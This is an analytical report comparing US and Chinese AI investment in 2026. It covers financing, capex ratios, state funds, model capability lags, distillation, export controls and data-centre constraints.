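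Investors have become less eager to buy these bonds. In February they placed almost $5 of orders for every $1 of bonds that the large technology companies sold, but by July they placed less than $2, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo in 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a summary of the Rhodium study. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds that month, it paid an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points on the longest-dated ones. Demand is still high enough to sell all the bonds, so borrowing has become slightly more expensive but not difficult.

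Meta also brings in partners. It has contributed about $8 billion for a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will cover the rest by renting the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029, and will have to pay that rent out of future revenue.

Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right about 2027, because Amazon is profitable and can sell bonds. But the four companies may spend 37% more in 2027 than in 2026, and they will need to borrow much more unless their operating cash flow grows by a similar amount.

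### Capital intensity in the two countries

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies seemed to be spending more cautiously than US companies, but the results for 2026 look very different. According to Liu, UBS calculated from third-quarter accounts that large Chinese cloud companies were spending 10% of their revenue and 50% of their operating cash flow on capex, compared with US figures of 27% and 71%.

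| Companies | Period | Capex as a share of revenue | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese cloud companies (UBS) | Third quarter of 2025 | 10% | 50% |
| US cloud companies (UBS) | Third quarter of 2025 | 27% | 71% |
| Alibaba | April–September 2026 | 22% | About 300% |
| Tencent | January–September 2026 | 27% | 106% |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 40% | 121% |
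| Meta | July–September 2026 | – | 106% |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | – | 125% |

The 2026 figures come from the companies' results. Alibaba's 300% is an estimate based on the assumption that free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. On that assumption, its operations brought in about 39 billion yuan over the six months, while its capex was 118 billion.

UBS's Chinese figures were unusually low because Tencent could not get enough chips in 2025. Its capex was only 7% of revenue in the third quarter of that year. This reflected the shortage and not just caution, and Tencent's spending rose steeply once it could buy more chips.

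Alibaba and Tencent still put a smaller share of their revenue into capital spending than Alphabet does, but they turn less of their revenue into cash. Alibaba's main business is online shopping, where margins are thin. Its e-commerce profit, before interest, tax and some other items, fell by 44% in the financial year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Capital spending at the same percentage of revenue is therefore harder for Alibaba to fund than for Alphabet.

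Morgan Stanley estimates that the US companies are spending almost all of their operating cash flow on capex, compared with an average of about 40% over the past decade.

### Why Rhodium expects money to limit China

Rhodium argues that China's AI companies are short of money as well as chips, and its partner Logan Wright thinks money will matter more in the long run. Rhodium cites weak AI revenue, pressure on the businesses that pay for AI, and the possibility that investors may lose interest.

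Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models, which is current subscription and usage income projected over a year, at about $10.7 billion. That is less than 8% of the $139 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026. ByteDance accounts for about $4 billion of the revenue and Alibaba for $2.4 billion. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is $40 billion and Anthropic's is $65 billion.

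Low prices explain much of the difference. A standard task costs 4 to 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, compared with $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best ones, according to 虎嗅网's summary of the Rhodium study. Many Chinese users pay nothing. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in under 1 million yuan a day, while Douyin earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising.

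This makes the AI spending dependent on older businesses, which rely on Chinese households. About 57% of the large cloud companies' revenue in 2025 came from e-commerce, entertainment and advertising tied to consumer spending, which is growing slowly. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Since Rhodium published its study in September, Alibaba and Tencent alone have reported free cash flow of minus 104 billion yuan for the third quarter.

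Private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the US, according to Stanford University figures in The Bamboo Works. Stan quotes the founder of DeepSeek as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

Start-ups like DeepSeek have few ways to raise money other than selling shares, because they lack Tencent's cash flow and the buildings that a bank would accept as security. Selling shares was easy for most of 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. In October DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion, with Tencent among the backers, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). The Stanford figure for 2025 is therefore badly out of date.

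The sums Chinese developers raise are still much smaller than those raised by American ones. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). That is about three times what the four Chinese developers raised in eight months.

Chinese start-ups may also find it harder to repeat those sales. The STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology market, fell 43% between late July and late November. Rhodium found that investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annual recurring revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, against 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Valuations that high have further to fall if investors become more cautious.

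### The companies' reply

The 8% figure leaves out most of the revenue from this spending. Alibaba's AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, or about $10.7 billion at an annual rate. That matches Rhodium's total for all Chinese AI models because Alibaba's figure includes the computing it rents to customers. Rhodium's total also excludes the extra advertising that Tencent and ByteDance sell because of better AI. But some of Alibaba's customers are AI start-ups, which can keep paying only as long as their investors keep funding them.

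AI revenue is far below data-centre investment in the US as well as in China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion is about 13% of the $800 billion that Rhodium expects US companies to invest in data centres in 2026. China's percentage is lower, but more than half the US figure.

Alibaba's cloud results support its case for spending first. The cloud and chip division's adjusted profit rose 121% in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). The division's profit was 14% of its revenue, up from 12% in the previous quarter. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses had profit margins of 39% and 34% in the first half of the year, though the companies measure profit slightly differently.

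Eddie Wu wants the division to reach a 20% margin and more than $100 billion of revenue from outside customers by 2030. Its total revenue is now running at about $36 billion a year, so it would have to grow by roughly 30% a year, which is the low end of his growth forecast for the coming year. The revenue target looks achievable if Alibaba can get the chips. His forecasts of recovering the cost of computing within three years and of positive cash flow by late 2028 also depend on prices holding up.

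Tencent's older businesses remain healthy. Without its new AI products, its operating profit would have grown by 8% in the third quarter, to 83.3 billion yuan. The new products lost 15.2 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *腾讯，想说爱你不容易* (2026), so Tencent could quickly raise its profit by spending less on them. But Pony Ma has told staff that AI is a matter of "life and death" for the company, so he is unlikely to cut back soon.

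Rhodium's argument is therefore stronger for the start-ups than for the three large companies. ByteDance and Tencent could both borrow much more, and for now chips are harder for them to get than loans. The chip shortage also holds down their spending. Money could become the tighter limit in the long run that Wright has in mind, once Chinese factories make enough chips.

### State funds and banks

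The Chinese government can cover some of the shortfall. China Banking News lists government budgets, state-dominated banks, state-backed venture funds and companies' own investment as the main sources of money for AI and related technology.

The largest pool of money is in government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to develop. They had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. This is several times Rhodium's forecast for AI spending in 2026, but the commitments built up over two decades and cover many industries. Nearly a quarter of the money the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies. A newer national fund for AI alone has 60 billion yuan, less than Tencent's capex for one quarter.

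Most of this money goes to chipmakers rather than to the companies that buy chips. Guidance funds and similar state bodies have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023. Banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Private investors supply most of the money for AI models, and Rhodium expects this to continue even if the state spends more. ByteDance and Tencent would benefit indirectly if the funds led to better and cheaper Chinese chips.

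Chinese authorities were reportedly considering a larger intervention: spending about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. That would average 400 billion yuan a year, or 43% of Rhodium's total for 2026. The plan isn't settled, and new buildings would help little without chips.

Some evidence suggests that state investors choose companies reasonably well. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of research from Stanford, found that government funds tended to back firms that had produced less software than those chosen by private investors, but that these firms grew faster afterwards. The money may have helped, or less developed firms may have more room to grow.

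Wang is more critical of how the funds work. They are meant to wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but their money passes through local officials, who change posts every three to five years, and private managers, who want quick results. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals let the investor demand its money back if the company misses a target, such as listing by a set date. Investors also crowd into whatever Beijing favours. Many data centres from the boom that began in 2023 stood idle or ran at 20–30% of capacity. Yet Wang thinks the same kind of wasteful competition helped build China's electric-car industry and could do the same for AI.

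Banks matter more to the large companies. Banks ask for less public disclosure than bond investors do and readily accept data centres as security. Tencent and Baidu can also borrow cheaply in yuan, paying about 2.6% on their long-term yuan bonds, while the large US cloud companies pay an average of 4.4% on theirs. Rhodium expects AI to make up only 1.5–2% of all investment in China even in 2027, so the banking system is big enough to lend much more.

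Smaller data-centre operators are a greater risk to lenders. More than half of China's new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 used lease finance, in which a finance company buys the equipment and the operator pays it back over time. Fifteen leasing companies lost money when a Sichuan operator that had raised money against its GPUs went bankrupt. GPUs are riskier collateral than office buildings because nobody knows what a three-year-old GPU will be worth, while a bank that takes over a failed office block can expect to find a tenant eventually.

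## What does the spending gap say about US–China competition in AI?

China's largest technology companies will spend at most about a fifth as much as their US peers in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models this year came out only about four to eight months after US models of similar ability. The spending gap is therefore a poor guide to the quality of each country's models, though a better one to how many users its companies can serve and how large a model they can train next. Export controls probably explain only a small part of the gap in dollars, and weak Chinese demand explains less of the gap than it seemed to in 2025.

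### Four interpretations of the gap

Analysts have drawn four different conclusions from the gap, and each implies something that the evidence from 2026 can test.

- The US has a lasting lead. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from a US security-research company, compares the two countries' funding, talent, models and computing. It judges that China is unlikely to overtake the US for long by 2030, Beijing's target date. If compute drives this lead, Chinese models should stay behind and probably fall further back.
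- The gap matters less than it looks. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, wrote in December 2025 that Chinese companies had built models of similar performance with a tenth of the capital spending, Liu reports. UBS expected Chinese models to catch up in 2026.
- The gap shows what Chinese companies can't buy. The investment bank CICC blames China's shortage of computing on restricted access to advanced chips, according to The Star. If that also explains the low spending, companies should have money they can't spend, and their budgets should rise when chips become available.
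- Chinese companies expect lower returns. A Reuters column from autumn 2025, reprinted by The Daily Star, argues that low prices and slow adoption keep budgets small, which in turn keeps Chinese companies away from the frontier. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* translates a Chinese commentary that saw the country's internet companies moving to the margins of the AI race. On this view, budgets should stay small even when chips are available.

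### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the US. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a similar method, which comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability level and each task a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests:

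probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every additional 200 points of ability roughly triples its odds of success. GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

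| Chinese model | Date | Measure | US model of similar ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Epoch AI's index | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | – | 1.2–1.6 months |

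The GLM-5.2 result comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01, calculated the two Kimi K3 results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), using preliminary scores for Epoch AI's index.

The two results for Kimi K3 differ by three to four months because the indexes reward different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at coding. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it came first in a ranking of models on building web pages. But on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found the model significantly below the latest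 US models at hacking tasks.

Developers' own figures show a smaller gap. DeepSeek's results put V4 about two months behind the US, compared with eight months in CAISI's estimate. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its tests before seeing any results, and some tests are private, so developers can't train models on those questions. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result.

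### Why the gap looks smaller in percentages

News reports often give the performance gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage of test scores, which makes it look very small. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October, also as the lowest on record. These figures can't all come from one scale, because Stanford's earlier figure is lower than both record lows.

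Percentage gaps between models also shrink when a test is too easy. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Averaging scores over many easy tests hides differences like this.

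### How the lag changes between releases

The lag is smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one arrives. If losing computing abroad doubled the time between Moonshot's major models from six months to 12, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German summary of press reports. If Moonshot were China's only leading developer, the longer interval would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were no further behind at release than the last.

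The time China needs to reach today's best US model can also be longer than the lag at release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projects from trends up to July that Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months later, with a range of about nine to 14 months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said in July that China was six to 18 months behind, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026).

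UBS's forecast that China would catch up in 2026 has not come true. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scores 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). The evidence that the US lead is growing is also weak so far. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, which is still within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

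### Are Chinese models much cheaper?

Chinese models cost far less to use than the best US models, partly because they are less capable. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap US model of about the same ability. DeepSeek V4 cost less on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more. This price advantage is much smaller than a comparison with the most expensive US models suggests.

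A low price doesn't show that a model was cheap to build, either. A company can charge little because its model runs efficiently, because it accepts a loss, or because its competitors give their models away. UBS's comparison has a similar weakness, because it compares model quality with total capital spending, most of which doesn't go toward training the best models.

### How a small model gap can accompany a large compute gap

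Training one model takes only a small part of a rich company's computing power. Liang estimated that a model as large as the biggest US ones would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is roughly 125,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than 1% of what the five largest US owners had at the end of 2025 and about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for China. Companies use the rest to serve users, run experiments and train other models. A country with a seventh as much computing power could therefore train a model of the same size if one of its companies had enough suitable chips.

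Later models also need less compute to reach the same level, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a country with a seventh of the compute would need almost three halvings, or about 22 months, to match the other country's earlier results. The measured lag is much shorter, so efficiency gains at that rate can't alone explain how short it is.

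Imitation probably explains some of the rest. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which saves much of the work of discovering good answers. According to scaling01, Anthropic has said several times that it traced distillation to Chinese developers, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it helps them. Reuters reported that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

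The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, since US developers block many hacking requests and a model can't learn from answers that were never given. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall, which doesn't fit this explanation.

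tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that China develops itself and those that it gets from the US. They put distillation and smuggled chips in the second group. The division matters for forecasts because a developer that depends on copying can follow closely but will find it hard to take the lead. It would also slow down if the US companies did.

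Open publication spreads progress within China as well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open too, according to excerpts from a leaked record of the meeting in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). A Chinese start-up can therefore build on a rival's best models instead of repeating the work behind them.

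Open models also reduce the computing power Chinese companies need to serve foreign users, who can run the models on their own chips. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud. But DeepSeek earns nothing from this use.

Lack of compute limits training more than inference, which Tencent expects Chinese chips to handle. According to 第一财经, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also told investors that computing efficiency was multiplying each year, so the same data centre would produce more output over time. Tencent's US competitors will benefit from efficiency gains too.

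### The models DeepSeek can't afford to train

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models. He said those models used about 800 billion parameters per token, while Chinese models used tens of billions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token.

A common rule of thumb turns such figures into training compute:

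training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens in the training data

Trained on the same amount of data, a model that uses 800 billion parameters would need almost eight times as much compute as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This comparison is rough, because Liang's figure for the largest models is an outsider's estimate and developers use different amounts of data.

In July, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If those chips are similar to H100s, DeepSeek had about a sixth of what Liang said he would need for training, an estimate that excluded chips for research.

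Money was only part of the problem, since DeepSeek could have paid for 50,000 GB300 chips but US rules don't let it buy them. It had just raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Installing that many chips would cost about $3.1 billion, based on the Bank of Italy economists' estimate of $4.5 million for a rack of 72.

Liang's alternative was to buy 200,000 Huawei 950 chips. At September's price of 250,000 yuan for the version suited to training, they would cost 50 billion yuan, nearly everything DeepSeek had raised. So export controls can make an otherwise affordable purchase unaffordable. They aren't the only limit on what DeepSeek can buy, since it would also have to pay for research and for the chips that serve its users.

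### When one company's compute matters more than a country's

A training run needs chips that one developer controls and can connect to each other. If a country has 2 million chips split equally among ten companies, each company has 200,000. A single company with all of another country's 1 million chips could run a training job five times as large as any of theirs.

China's compute is probably more divided among companies than that of the US, although no public estimate covers every Chinese company. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips were about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for all of China, while Google alone had more than twice the Chinese total. Colossus 2, a single US data centre, has more than half as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

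For the same reason, ByteDance's budget may be more informative than China's share of world spending. If ByteDance could buy Liang's 50,000 GB300s, they would cost about a tenth of its $30 billion plan. But it also has to run Doubao and Douyin and serve its cloud customers, so only part of its computing capacity is available for training.

Having many developers also helps China because if one company fails or trains a poor model, another can take its place. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading US developers with dozens in China. CAISI's evaluations fit this description. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot had China's best model in November 2025. DeepSeek had taken the lead by April 2026, and Kimi K3 put Moonshot among the leaders again in July, a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

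This variety may not last if models keep getting larger. Liang expects fewer Chinese companies to build their own base models, because he thinks too many do now. The remaining companies could each have more chips, but China would lose some of the variety that Gul admires.

### How much of the gap do export controls explain?

Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Tencent blamed a chip shortage for its low spending in 2025, then spent far more in 2026. Liang said DeepSeek would ideally spend the money it had raised on chips within six months, and would buy as many as it could at a reasonable price.

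The unfilled orders are small compared with the spending gap, however. Nvidia can't deliver about $32 billion of the $35 billion in RTX cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered. That is about 5% of the $661 billion gap between US and Chinese spending in Rhodium's figures for 2026.

The companies would probably order more if they could buy Nvidia's best chips. Even an order five times as large, at $175 billion, would equal only about a quarter of the gap. It would also exceed what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on all their AI infrastructure this year, so they would struggle to pay for it. According to a leak in December 2025, ByteDance planned to raise its yearly spending on Nvidia chips by only 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion) if it could buy the H200.

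Export controls seem to affect models more than budgets. The Information, as cited by KIberblick, reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Z.ai has moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November 2026 to the end of the year, and the new US rule could push the release into 2027. These details come from insiders, who may be trying to influence Washington or their own investors, but the details match what Tencent told its shareholders.

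Both US and Chinese policy hold down Chinese companies' spending, since Beijing also keeps most H200s out. The low spending is also a poor measure of China's ambition. CICC put total private and state spending on AI in recent years at $165 billion in China and $563 billion in the US. China's total is 29% of the American one, well above the ratio for big companies' capital spending in 2026. State money for chips and other basic technology probably accounts for some of the difference.

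### Is Chinese demand too weak?

The Reuters column describes a cycle that keeps Chinese AI budgets small. Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt cloud computing, and many suppliers compete for customers by cutting prices. Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97%, and ByteDance cut its Doubao prices by up to 63%. Low prices reduce profits, so investors value the companies less and managers prefer useful products to expensive research. The companies then lack a model good enough to justify higher prices.

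Chinese companies have since spent much more than this argument implies.

| Measure | Figure in the 2025 column | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba's capex as a share of revenue | About 15% on average over three years | 22% (April–September) |
| Tencent's capex as a share of revenue | Low teens in 2025 | 27% (January–September) |
| Alibaba's cloud profit margin | 9.2% in 2027 | 14% (July–September) |

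The first and third figures in the middle column were analysts' forecasts, and the second was Tencent's own guidance. The results don't refute the column's account of 2025, but they show that small budgets didn't prevent larger ones later.

Daily token use by Chinese models has also risen more than 1,000-fold in two years, according to Wu. Suppliers seem to be short of capacity rather than customers. Liang said DeepSeek's sales of model access could reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 if demand kept growing and the company could buy more GPUs. Alibaba and Microsoft are short of capacity too, so the shortage isn't specific to China.

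The column's point about low prices is still convincing. Chinese customers use a lot of AI but pay little for it, and Chinese AI models bring in only about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Stan quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who compares the Chinese companies to a runner on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

Some of this is the suppliers' choice. Liang said DeepSeek could charge more without losing much business, and that it sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. If so, even cheap AI can give a quick return. He added that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were several times higher, which would make the same prices far less profitable for them.

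### Power and local opposition in the US

US companies have the money and the chips, but they can't always find buildings with power for them. CICC says the US has prioritised data centres and the energy to run them, and attributes the contrast with China partly to how each country funds AI. Wu reports that opposition to new sites has spread across parts of the US and Europe since mid-2026. Residents object to rising electricity costs and the resources data centres use, and some projects have stalled.

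China faces less resistance to building data centres, but the sums are modest. In the first seven months of 2026, suppliers won at least 158 data-centre contracts worth more than 100 million yuan each. Together these were worth just over 113 billion yuan ($17 billion), about half of Meta's capital spending in the third quarter. Telecoms operators, not AI developers, awarded more than half of these contracts.

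US delays would have to be severe to close the compute gap. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the US, and its official capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. At that rate, China would need almost two years to catch up even if the US added nothing. If US compute only doubled each year, China would need about six years. Both calculations assume China can keep nearly tripling its capacity every year, which depends on how many chips it can make or import.
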